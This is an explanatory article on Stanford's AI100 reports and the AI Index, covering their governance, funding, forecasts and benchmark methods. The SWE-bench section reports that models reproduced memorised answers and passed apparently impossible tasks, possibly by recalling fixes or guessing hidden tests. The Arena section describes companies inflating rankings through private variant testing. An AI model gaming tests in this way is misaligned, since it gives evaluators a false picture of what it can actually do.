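# Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI and the AI Index

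## What are AI100 and the AI Index, and who runs them?

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) and the AI Index are long-running projects at Stanford University that follow the development of artificial intelligence. Every five years, AI100 recruits a panel of researchers, asks them where the field stands and where it is going, and publishes their answers. The AI Index's staff compile data every year, largely from other organisations, on subjects such as research papers, investment, the performance of AI models and public opinion.

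The Index grew out of AI100 in 2017, and both are now based at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), so they are easy to confuse. They need different kinds of checking. An AI100 report gives the considered opinion of a group of specialists, while checking a figure in the Index requires finding out who did the counting and what they counted.

Both projects often use the following terms. Generative AI means models that produce new text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scaling means improving models by training them with more compute and data. Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* that the latest AI100 panel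 credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021.

### From a one-year panel to a hundred-year study

AI100 goes back to 2008, when the computer scientist Eric Horvitz was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers. Horvitz commissioned a one-year study of long-term AI futures, which he later described in *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014), the memo that set out the case for AI100. The study's panel worked in three groups. One covered the near term, another the more speculative long-term outcomes, and the third the legal and ethical problems that might follow once machines could perceive, learn, reason and act in the world. The panel met for the last time in February 2009 at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. The mood was optimistic on the whole, but the panel's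 charter also required each group to list its concerns and what needed more work.

Horvitz thought many of the items on that list were too large for a single gathering, so he proposed instead a standing programme that would revisit the subject over a century and build an archive for later panels to use.

Another reason given in the memo is that Horvitz worried at least as much about AI arriving too slowly as about its risks. Useful prototypes in healthcare, education and transport already existed in 2014, but nobody was putting them into wide use. By Horvitz's account, people were dying and money was being lost as a result. He predicted that such delays and missed opportunities would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had raised about AI, but he still wanted those concerns studied, including the possibility that powerful systems might one day be hard to control.

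Horvitz thought a university would be the most stable host for a study meant to last so long. He took the proposal to colleagues at Stanford in early 2014, and the university accepted it that June. John Hennessy, then Stanford's president, said the university felt "obliged and qualified to host a conversation" about how AI would affect later generations. AI100 included the remark in its slides for a 2015 conference.

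The memo ends with 18 topics for the study to follow. Some are predictable, such as privacy, law, ethics, jobs and warfare, while others are more specific. Under democracy, Horvitz asked what happens when people can train systems to covertly change how others vote. Under crime, he imagined malware that draws inferences about a person across all of their devices and runs small experiments to improve its methods. Under ethics, he asked whether a system that sounds human on the telephone should have to disclose that it is automated. Other topics include neuroscience, consciousness, and the difficulty of handing control from an automated system back to a person, for which he cited the near-disaster of China Airlines flight 006.

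Horvitz devoted a separate entry to loss of control, asking whether it is possible, how it might happen and what research would make it less likely. He added that people's anxieties need an answer even where they are unwarranted. Another entry, on public communication, covers the risk that fear of losing control, which some consider premature, might slow or stop beneficial research.

The memo consists almost entirely of questions and contains very few forecasts, so little in it can be judged right or wrong. Its first topic, however, is how well researchers have predicted advances in AI, and AI100 has since become a source of evidence on that question.

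### The Standing Committee, the Study Panel and the money

A rotating group of scholars called the Standing Committee oversees AI100. It frames the questions for each report, recruits a Study Panel of experts to write it, and takes the finished report to governments and others who might use it. Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, chairs the committee, and according to AI100 its members come from sociology, ethics and economics as well as computer science. Under Horvitz's plan, each panel works for about a year and then disbands, while the Standing Committee remains. A faculty director at Stanford handles administration.

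AI100 has issued three reports, in 2016, 2021 and November 2026. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, led the latest panel. Its report covered 12 standing questions and two "deep dives", according to Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), the announcement of a talk on the report. The standing questions date from 2021, and each panel now answers the same ones, so readers can compare the 2021 and 2026 answers. The reports follow a five-year schedule, with the next due in 2031.

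The Standing Committee chooses both the questions and the panel members, which narrows the range of likely answers before a panel first meets. This gives the committee considerable indirect influence over the report, though it does not write it.

AI100 is funded by an endowment, a gift that the university invests so that the income pays for the work. Horvitz's (2016) slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, give the endowment's term as "as long as Stanford exists". AI100's 2015 slides call Horvitz's signed list of topics the "Donors' Framing Memo", which puts him among the donors. AI100 therefore has its own industry connection, because Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer when the second report appeared, as GeekWire noted at the time. An endowment weakens that kind of tie, since a donor who has already given the money cannot threaten to withhold next year's.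 Horvitz had his influence at the start, through the memo, which is public.

### How the AI Index began and grew

Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, had the idea for the Index and recruited three others to a founding committee: Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, then at MIT, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI. They complained that people were arguing about AI without the figures to settle anything. "In many ways, we are flying blind," Shoham said in Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*. The first edition, which Gray (2017) quoted for the World Economic Forum, opened with the same phrase.

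That edition came out in 2017 as part of AI100. The Irish Times reported that it showed a 14-fold rise since 2000 in the number of active American start-ups developing AI and a sixfold rise in the venture capital going into them each year. It also tracked the share of jobs that called for AI skills. Such counts measure the amount of activity around a technology but not how good the technology is. MIT IDE, the MIT centre that Brynjolfsson directed, quoted the founders as offering the edition as "a starting point for the conversation" about measurement. Shoham said that the project would succeed only as a community effort. This meant asking other organisations for their data, and the Index still works that way.

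The Index soon left AI100. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) already listed Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative as its publisher; HAI, the institute, followed in 2019. The four founders had become a nine-member Steering Committee, which directs the Index and is separate from AI100's Standing Committee. The second edition included a first look at diversity in the field, according to Lab Manager's *Survey of AI Trends Finds Advances in Working with Human Languages*.

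The fourth edition, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021), had seven chapters. The team surveyed more than 140 readers in government, industry and academia about what they wanted changed. Among other things, readers wanted to compare countries, so the team gathered more data for those comparisons. No edition is dated 2020, so the 2026 report is the ninth.

The ninth edition came out in April 2026. It is 423 pages long, according to SRI (2026). Its nine chapters cover research and development, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and public opinion. Science and medicine each have their own chapter for the first time. Sha Sajadieh of Stanford edited it, and Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault chaired the Steering Committee. Perrault had served on the committee since the first edition and ran SRI's Artificial Intelligence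 Center from 1988 to 2017. Gil works at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute and, like Horvitz, is a former president of the AAAI.

The leadership has since changed. An undated member list on Stanford HAI's *People of AI Index* page shows Gil as co-chair with Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce's research arm, who is next in line as chair. The list no longer includes Perrault. If the Index keeps to its usual schedule, the tenth edition will come out in spring 2027.

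### How independent is the Index?

Gil and Perrault's team promotes the Index as independent. The introduction to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that organisations with a stake in AI's success produce much of the data about it, and offers the Index as the neutral alternative. On its page for the project, Stanford HAI promises "unbiased, rigorously vetted, and globally sourced data". Gil told Ballon in *AI in 2026* (2026) that the Index is an objective snapshot in a field with more hype than facts.

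The same introduction lists the employers of the 18 Steering Committee members. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and James Manyika is a senior executive at Google. Juan Carlos Niebles has posts at Salesforce and Stanford, and Shoham has one at AI21 Labs, which builds language models. Terah Lyons works for JPMorgan Chase. Most of the others are academics, but five of the 18 hold senior posts at HAI, so the phrase "independent initiative at HAI" can't mean independent of HAI. Presumably the team mean that no outside body has a say over the findings.

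HAI says it relies on philanthropic support, and it accepts gifts specifically for the Index. The 2026 edition shows its supporting partners as logos. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), a third-party summary, identifies them as Google, OpenAI, the US National Science Foundation, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the analytics company Quid and the consulting firm Infosys, but gives no amounts. If this list is right, two of the companies whose models the Index compares also help fund it. Infosys also belongs to Stanford HAI's corporate affiliate programme.

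This can matter even if nobody falsifies a number. A yearly report of this size involves hundreds of choices about which benchmarks to show, which comparison to put first and which awkward subject to leave for another year, and people tend to see the measures their own industry uses as the natural ones. The 2026 edition, for example, lists among its main findings that Anthropic's best model was ahead of its Chinese competitors in March 2026. That may be correct, but it would raise fewer doubts in a report without an Anthropic co-founder on the committee. Clark had also been co-chair from 2019 to 2024, a period that includes Anthropic's founding and first years.

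The Index responds mostly by being open. It names the employers, puts its raw data and charts online for anyone to check, and credits contributors chapter by chapter. Niebles and Shoham both contributed to the chapter on technical performance, where the Index compares models, and Manyika contributed to the chapters on the economy and on science. Clark is named on the report as a whole but not in any chapter's credits.

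The Index's contents also suggest that it is independent of AI companies. Its main findings in 2026 included that companies report their safety results far less consistently than their capabilities. The co-chairs wrote that the leading laboratories were disclosing less and that independent tests did not always confirm developers' claims. A committee speaking for those companies would be unlikely to lead with such criticism. Still, bias would be unlikely to show in findings that everybody in the field already accepts.

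Stanford's public pages on the Index's governance record no instance of a sponsor or committee member changing or blocking a finding. This is weak evidence either way, since an institution is unlikely to publish such an instance on its own pages. The 2026 introduction also gives no rule on when a member with a commercial interest should stand aside, though one would be easy to add. Membership has changed slightly. None of the six new members Stanford HAI (2026) announced in January came from a company that sells AI models, and the later list moves Clark to emeritus status, but it also puts a Salesforce executive in line for the chair.

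Even if disinterested scholars replaced the whole committee, a harder problem would remain, because the Index uses data from companies with a stake in AI. The 2026 edition acknowledges data from organisations including LinkedIn and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises companies on adopting AI. It also lists Quid, which is apparently both a supplier and a sponsor. The Index's staff can check such data for consistency and ask how a supplier produced them, but they cannot recount LinkedIn's users or interview McKinsey's respondents again.

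## How do AI100's panels judge AI's progress, and how have their judgements held up?

AI100's panels rely less on other people's data than the AI Index does, because they mostly publish their own judgement. A panel reads the research, argues about it for most of a year and writes a report that all its members can accept. It has no formal scoring rule and does not attach probabilities to its predictions.

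The preface and acknowledgements of AI100's second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), describe how it was produced. The Standing Committee first funded two workshops in 2019, chosen from more than 100 proposals. One dealt with AI predictions of human behaviour, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and the other with AI in caring work. The committee then wrote the panel's instructions and recruited Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, as chair. The panel's 17 members began work in autumn 2020 and could not meet in person because of the pandemic. They thank the committee for comments on everything from tone to word choice, so it influenced the text as well as the questions. They also thank the committee's chair, Peter Stone, for negotiating ways around "not-uncommon differences of opinion".

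The report does not record what those differences were or who held which view, so a reader can't tell whether all 17 members believed a given sentence or just didn't object to it. Many of the forecasts also lack a date, and a forecast that something will happen "in the near future" is hard to prove wrong.

The method lets a panel take on questions that nobody knows how to measure, such as whether judges trust risk scores too much. In Stanford HAI's *New Report Assesses Progress and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Stone presented the members' inside knowledge of the field as a distinctive strength. But insiders have built their careers on particular approaches, and some work for companies with products to sell. The 2021 panel included people from Google, LinkedIn and Sony AI.

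Other forecasters make their predictions easier to check. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who sat on the 2016 panel, published his own dated predictions in January 2018, some running to 2050. He promised to review them every New Year's Day, as he did in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*. The investor Nathan Benaich also grades his past predictions every year, as he explains in *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026). AI100's nearest equivalent is a set of notes that the 2021 panel wrote on the 2016 report. The panel was asked to say what had changed and what had not, which is a looser test than marking each forecast right or wrong.

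### The 2016 report: AI in a North American city

Stone, of the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the first panel before he chaired the Standing Committee. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, came out in September 2016 and focused on a typical North American city. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) explains that the panel chose eight domains where AI was already starting to affect urban life: transport, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety, employment and entertainment. The report did not cover military uses.

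Self-driving cars worked, but they spread much more slowly than the panel expected. It repeated an outside forecast that they would be in wide use by 2020, and expected self-driving trucks and delivery vehicles as well. Early in 2025, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) listed commercial robotaxis from Waymo, Google's sister company, only in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Waymo's rival Cruise had suspended its service in 2023 after a series of incidents, and its owner, General Motors, later gave up on robotaxis.

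The panel did better on home robots. It expected special-purpose machines to deliver packages and clean offices, but thought that cost and mechanical difficulty would limit robots to narrow jobs for the foreseeable future. According to press summaries of the 2026 AI Index, robots have a 12% success rate on household tasks, so a general-purpose household robot still looks some way off. I would count this forecast as correct, although "the foreseeable future" is vague enough to make it hard to prove wrong.

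The panel also expected AI to replace tasks rather than whole jobs in the near term. This prediction is harder to judge because, even in 2026, Stanford HAI described the evidence on AI's effects on work as contested.

The panel's best-known conclusion was that it saw no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. In the same passage, it wrote that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, objected to this line in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He knew of no earlier case in which serious AI researchers had publicly held that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He compared the claim to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure, and complained that the panel gave no argument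 for it.

In the panel's defence, the sentence was drawing a contrast with films, and a "race of robots" is a narrower idea than superhuman AI. It was also fair to say in 2016 that no such robots were "on the horizon". But neither defence supports the claim that they are probably not even possible, which is about what anyone could ever build and needed an argument. I think Russell's objection is right on that point.

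The second report came closest to an official reply. In AI100's *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021), the new panel wrote that the implications of losing meaningful control over AI systems were becoming more concerning as the systems grew more capable. It pointed to research on making AI less dependent on explicit objectives, which people easily get wrong, and its footnote cites the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded. The panel had clearly moved towards his position, though it didn't mention the dispute.

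### The 2021 report: twelve questions to ask again

The second panel widened the subject from North American cities to the world. It was also the first to answer the standing questions, which the Standing Committee drew up because, as Eric Horvitz had remarked, it takes at least two points to define a line. AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) 2021 report released* (2021) lists them, along with two more that came out of the workshops. In shortened form, the 12 are:

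1. Which pictures show important progress in AI and its influence?
2. What are the most important advances?
3. Which open grand challenges are the most inspiring?
4. How much progress has there been in understanding human intelligence?
5. What are the prospects for more general AI?
6. How has public feeling about AI changed, and how should the public be informed?
7. How should governments act to make sure that AI is developed and used responsibly?
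8. What should academia and industry each do?
9. What are the most promising opportunities?
10. What are the most pressing dangers?
11. How has AI affected social and economic relationships?
12. Does building human ways of thinking into machines work in the long run?

The questions stay the same, but the panel members change. Press accounts of the 2026 report name seven of its 12 panel members, and only one of those seven, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, also served in 2021. Changes in the answers may therefore reflect the new membership as well as changes in the world.

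AI100's 2021 panel wrote in *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* that all of the leading AI applications at the time were narrow, meaning that each excelled at specific tasks. This was a mostly fair description of the products people were using in 2021, although GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, could already attempt many kinds of task from written instructions. The description was out of date by 2026, when Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the next panel, said that powerful general-purpose tools had gone from speculation to everyday reality since 2021.

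AI100's panel discussed GPT-3 when it covered the limits of AI. The model had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, more than ten times as many as the previous record-holder. The panel cited an OpenAI calculation that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. It called such growth in model size "unsupportable".

Read literally, this was correct. Doubling every three and a half months means growing about elevenfold a year. GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations to train in 2020, so the same trend would have put the largest run at about 10^30 by late 2026, about five million times as many. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models his company released that year took fewer than 10^26. Other developers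 may have used more, but they are very unlikely to have used ten thousand times more.

Language models were far from their limits in 2021, though a reader at the time could easily have taken the passage to mean the opposite. A few hundred times GPT-3's compute, together with better methods, was enough to change the field. The panel asked how long the growth could continue, but it mattered more what models would be able to do before it slowed.

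The panels' judgements are easier to test in mathematics. In 2021, AI100's panel reviewed a list of grand challenges that the computer scientist Raj Reddy had drawn up in 1988. It judged that researchers had fully or significantly met some of them, including a champion chess machine and a telephone that translates, and put mathematical discovery among those still open. That was true at the time, but it was out of date within five years. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, a gold medal, at the International Mathematical Olympiad, up from 28 points and silver the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Olympiad problems have known answers, so a medal isn't a discovery, but models have since proved results that mathematicians had left open. The 2026 panel listed mathematics among the fields that AI was already transforming.

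The panel's answer on dangers also has a mixed record. It dealt mainly with people trusting automated decisions too much, such as those of an algorithm from the health company Optum that selected patients for extra care. Its designers had kept race out of the data but built it to predict each patient's future cost. Care for Black patients cost on average $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same needs, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. The panel also warned that deepfakes and automated propaganda could undermine any shared sense of truth. That warning has held up well, since the 2026 panel concluded that people can no longer assume photographs and recordings are genuine.

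The same answer doesn't mention the use of AI to break into computer systems, which the 2026 panel calls a major area of risk. Horvitz had already raised intelligent malware in his 2014 memo. The answer has one sentence on weapons and surveillance, although the panel that wrote it used military AI as a case study in its answer on governments.

### The 2026 report: AI goes mainstream

The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. Its panel had 12 members, five fewer than in 2021, and included the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker and Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the textbook.

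Many of the panel's 12 takeaways describe things that have already happened. The panel says that military AI has gone from speculation to transforming active wars, and that a few American and Chinese developers control the most advanced systems. The German version of the list, in idw's *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (2026), gives more detail than Smith's brief English one. For example, it includes the panel's claim that AI has cut some scientific research from years to months or weeks.

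The panel also criticizes how this came about. It finds that the public has had little say while AI changes billions of lives, and that governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security, with little agreement between them. According to Stanford HAI's summary of a Financial Times article, the panel wants people to see the deployment of AI as a collective choice rather than something technology makes inevitable.

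The panels' tone on risk has changed greatly in ten years. The first panel reassured readers by contrasting reality with films. The third says that risks that once looked like pure science fiction are now emerging.

The panel makes few forecasts that can be scored in 2031. It expects fundamental change before long in other fields whose members think they are immune to AI, but does not name those fields in the takeaway. It also says that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise us as much as the last five did. That is honest, but almost any outcome would fit it. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, quotes the panel's warning that its own report "will be out of date by the time you read it".

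The panel admits that the field misjudged its own progress. Wooldridge's talk at Stanford was to return to the 2021 predictions and ask why insiders had underestimated how far AI would get by scaling the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. The 2021 report suggests part of an answer, since its passage on GPT-3 treats scaling mainly as a cost that would become unsustainable. The method probably contributed too. It would have been hard to include a forecast of very rapid progress in a text that 17 people had to agree on, because many researchers in 2021 would have considered it extreme.

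### Is scaling reaching its limits?

The 2026 panel says that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is now running into limits. Constantin reports that this is because new, high-quality data is scarce and compute for the most advanced models is too expensive. The panel expects developers to turn to smarter algorithms, smaller models and more inference-time compute, which means giving a finished model longer to work on each problem.

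Two pieces of evidence appeared within a month of the report. The first concerns pretraining, the stage at which a model learns by predicting text. Researchers measure its prediction error as a loss, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the independent evaluator METR calculated from OpenAI's published figures for its own models that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute and data, would suggest a slowdown, because each further improvement needs a larger multiple of both.

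This is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining has stopped producing gains and that progress must now come from longer reasoning. It does not show that the panel was wrong about data or compute, because better methods can also lower the loss. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so the trend may differ for other kinds of text or at other companies.

Kaplan writes in his post that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. That supports the panel's expectation of smarter algorithms, though by his account the shift had begun well before the report. It is harder to reconcile with the panel's first claim, that scaling deserves the main credit. The contributions of algorithms and scaling are hard to separate, since better algorithms get more out of each unit of compute, and researchers need compute to find them. Kaplan still calls compute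 "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits the panel's view that a shortage of it would hurt.

The panel seems right that developers can't rely on size alone, but the evidence so far suggests that progress in pretraining isn't slowing as a result. Neither METR's calculation nor Kaplan's remarks settle whether good data are running out. Both also rely on figures from companies that sell the models, and the Index has the same problem with its suppliers.

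### Is AI paying its way?

The panel judges that "AI is not yet paying its way". Constantin reports this as meaning that AI's effect does not yet show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, even though spending on data centres and chips has surpassed earlier investment booms. The panel also says that the chip-maker Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of the American stock market's gains in 2025. That shows how much investors expect from AI, but not that the companies buying the chips have earned their money back.

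Revenue, at least, is growing very fast. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of Benaich's report, puts the combined revenue run-rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by late summer. A run-rate projects recent sales over a full year. Customers are paying for AI, so it would be a mistake to take the panel's sentence to mean that they won't.

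However, the revenue run-rate doesn't show the return on investment, because it leaves out costs. A developer has to pay for staff, electricity and computing out of its sales, and the data centres have to earn back what they cost to build before the chips wear out or become obsolete. A $100 billion data centre that lasted five years would cost $20 billion a year, before running costs.

The $105 billion is income for the two developers but an expense for the businesses that buy from them. Those businesses presumably expect to gain more than they spend, but the amount they spend doesn't show whether they do. The sum is also small compared with an American economy of roughly $30 trillion, so it's not very surprising that it doesn't show up in the macroeconomic data.

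The cost of running a model to reach a given score is also falling. According to PyTorchKR, it has dropped by about 47% a quarter since 2023, which compounds to more than 90% a year. This helps customers directly, but it helps developers only if they don't have to pass on all of the saving in lower prices or spend it on running larger models for longer. The panel's "not yet" is therefore compatible with the boom in revenue, but it is one of the panel's 2026 judgements most likely to need revising before 2031.

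## How does the AI Index measure what models can do and what they take to train?

The AI Index team usually collects benchmark scores from others and does not test the models itself. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), the ninth edition's chapter comparing models, lists its sources as leaderboards, public repositories, and the companies' own papers, blog posts and product announcements. The team assumes that companies report their scores accurately.

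That is a large assumption, partly because a score depends on more than the model. On a programming test, for example, a model can score higher with a better harness, the software through which it opens files, runs commands and submits its answer. The chapter's timeline of releases gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software faults, while its chart of the same test shows 71.4%. For the chart, the team used only results from one shared harness. The higher figure presumably comes from Anthropic's launch announcement, and both numbers may be correct. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research group that supplies much of the Index's data on models, reports that re-tested models did significantly better after the group upgraded its harness and token limits in February 2026.

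The chapter's data end on different dates. Its series for GAIA, a test of general AI assistants, stops in September 2025, while its Arena ratings run to March 2026. The team describes the scores as current to early 2026.

The appendix gives no rule for adding or dropping benchmarks, but saturation explains some of the changes. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, stopped separating the best models, so the chapter now charts the harder MMLU-Pro, which offers ten possible answers to each question. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo scored about one percentage point apart on MMLU and nine apart on MMLU-Pro. By early 2026 the top models were also close together on MMLU-Pro, with the first 15 within just over four points of each other. Because new tests keep replacing old ones, readers will always see models struggling with something, even in a year of rapid progress.

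The team also estimates that between 2% and 42% of questions are invalid on nine widely used benchmarks, with the highest rate on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the team's chart labels the axis "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious items that turned out to be faulty. If so, reviewers rejected about 21 of the 50 GSM8K questions that a statistical filter had ranked as most doubtful, which would be a much milder finding than 42% of the whole test being invalid.

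### What does "100% of the human baseline" mean?

One chart in the chapter puts 11 benchmarks on a single scale by comparing each year's best model with people:

figure shown = (model's score ÷ human baseline) × 100

Suppose people score 80 out of 100 on a test and the best model scores 76. The chart shows 95%, although the model missed 24% of the points. If the model improves to 84, the chart shows 105%.

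The people whose scores set the human baseline, shown as 100%, differ from test to test. On OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, they were computer science students, who completed about 72% of the tasks. The best model completed 66.3%, or 92% of the baseline. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts scored 81.2%, so a model that scores 93% is at 115% of the baseline. For MMMU, which combines text with diagrams and charts, the baseline Stanford HAI gives is the score of the best human expert.

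The human baseline also depends on the test conditions. On LongBench v2, a reading test that isn't on the chart, experts scored 53.7% with a 15-minute limit. The best model's 57.7% would count as 107% of that baseline, but experts would presumably have scored higher with more time.

The baseline also limits how far above 100% a model can go. A perfect model reaches 123% with a baseline of 81.2%, but only 105% with a baseline of 95%, so comparing how far different lines rise above human level makes little sense. The chart also leaves out Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, two of the hardest tests in the chapter, perhaps because neither has a simple human score to divide by.

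### Did models learn to fix nearly every software fault?

In the first of its main findings for 2026, the AI Index reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose in one year from 60% to near 100% of the human baseline. One sentence in the Index's own chapter omits the human baseline and has performance rising from about 60% to "close to 100%". Only the surrounding paragraph makes clear that this is a comparison with people. Quoted alone, the sentence would suggest that models could fix almost every problem in the test.

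Models couldn't yet solve every task in SWE-bench Verified. The best raw score in the chapter's chart is 76.8%, from February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published the same month, reports a record of 80.9%.

Readers cannot check the conversion because the human score does not appear in the chart's footnote, the passage on SWE-bench or the appendix's note on benchmarks. If a raw score of 77% to 81% counts as 95% to 100% of the human baseline, that baseline must be between 77% and 85%. This is odd, because people had already fixed every fault in the test. If those fixes were the baseline, it would be 100%, and the best model would be at about 80% of human level.

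The test has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the code from before a repair and a description of the fault, then tries to fix it by changing the code. The grader then runs two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone, and the other checks that everything else still works. OpenAI produced this version in 2024 by having software developers filter a set of 1,699 tasks, with three people reviewing each one.

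Despite that filtering, Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" and has estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks contain errors. OpenAI's later audit found more errors. Its reviewers examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a detail that the task never mentioned. In one case, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name failed.

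OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of original fixes or task descriptions, and Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same. It may have had an interest in abandoning a benchmark on which a rival often leads, but its evidence also counted against its own model. OpenAI published the audit seven weeks before the Index came out, yet the Index still presented the test as "a key coding benchmark" and did not mention the audit in its passage on SWE-bench.

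Models have since scored well above the results in the Index. Vals AI, a testing company that supplies several of the Index's charts, has archived the benchmark. Its breakdown by difficulty implies that Claude Opus 5 solved about 97% of the tasks, or all but 16. OpenAI's audit had found about 82 tasks that were extremely hard or impossible to pass as written, so the model must have passed at least about 66 of them. It may have remembered the fixes or guessed what the hidden tests required, or OpenAI may have overstated how flawed the tasks were. Whatever the reason, the last 15 points or so on this test are poor evidence of skill at repairing software.

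Passing the tests is also a lower standard than the one working programmers apply. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written repairs without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs, all of which the projects had accepted at the time, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore scored the models relative to that 68%. Even with this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automatic grader's, and about half of the repairs that had passed the tests would not have gone into the project. The reviewers rejected some for their style and others because they didn't properly fix the fault.

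METR warns against treating this as a limit on what models can do, since each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, as a human programmer would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may have narrowed. But the study shows that a usable human baseline requires putting people's work through the same review as the models' work and publishing the result.

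### Has the gap between American and Chinese models closed?

The Index's second main finding is that this gap has "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), HAI's summary of the report, covers this finding under the heading "The Lead Evaporates".

The 2.7% comes from a single source, Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of 1,464.

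On a chess-style scale, the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Leaving ties aside, users should prefer the American model in about 56 votes out of 100. The percentage lead means very little because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every Arena rating would cut the lead to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4%, but neither would change the model's expected share of the votes.

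The American lead was larger than it had been a year earlier. In February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 was five points behind the best American model, a gap that predicts a vote of about 51 to 49. "Effectively closed" fairly describes both gaps as measures of which answers people prefer in a chat. The gap may be different on harder tasks, and the Index's own charts from early 2026 show how much the result depends on the test.

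| Test | Best American model | Best Chinese model | American lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorpFin v2: reading long credit agreements | 67.0% | 68.3% | −1.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing software | 76.8% | 75.8% | 1.0 |
| MMLU-Pro: broad knowledge | 91.2% | 87.8% | 3.4 |
| MMMU: questions with images | 88.2% | 84.3% | 3.9 |
| Finance Agent v1.1: a junior analyst's tasks | 63.3% | 54.5% | 8.9 |
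| Vibe Code Bench: building whole web applications | 57.6% | 31.5% | 26.1 |

Each chart covers only a selection of models, so some charts may omit a stronger Chinese model. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, American models had the 15 best results, scoring from 38.5% to 84.6%. The gap between American and Chinese models looked small on questions about knowledge and documents, but it was still wide on some tasks that require a model to build something or work out an unfamiliar rule.

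Saturation can also hide a gap between models. In Vals AI's archived SWE-bench results, DeepSeek V4 Pro is less than one point behind Claude Opus 5. When both models solve nearly every problem, the test cannot show which would do better on harder ones.

The Index team reports criticism of Arena. *The leaderboard illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, argues that companies can distort the ranking by privately testing several versions of a model. Ratings depend partly on luck, so a company that tests ten versions and publishes the best one will tend to get a flattering score. The study also found that some companies receive more Arena data than others, and that training on this data improves results on Arena-style tests. Sara Hooker, a co-author, later served on AI100's 2026 panel. Stanford HAI adds that voters can favour longer answers or a particular style, neither of which makes an answer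 correct. The chapter presents Arena as a complement to other tests, but the headline about China relies on it alone.

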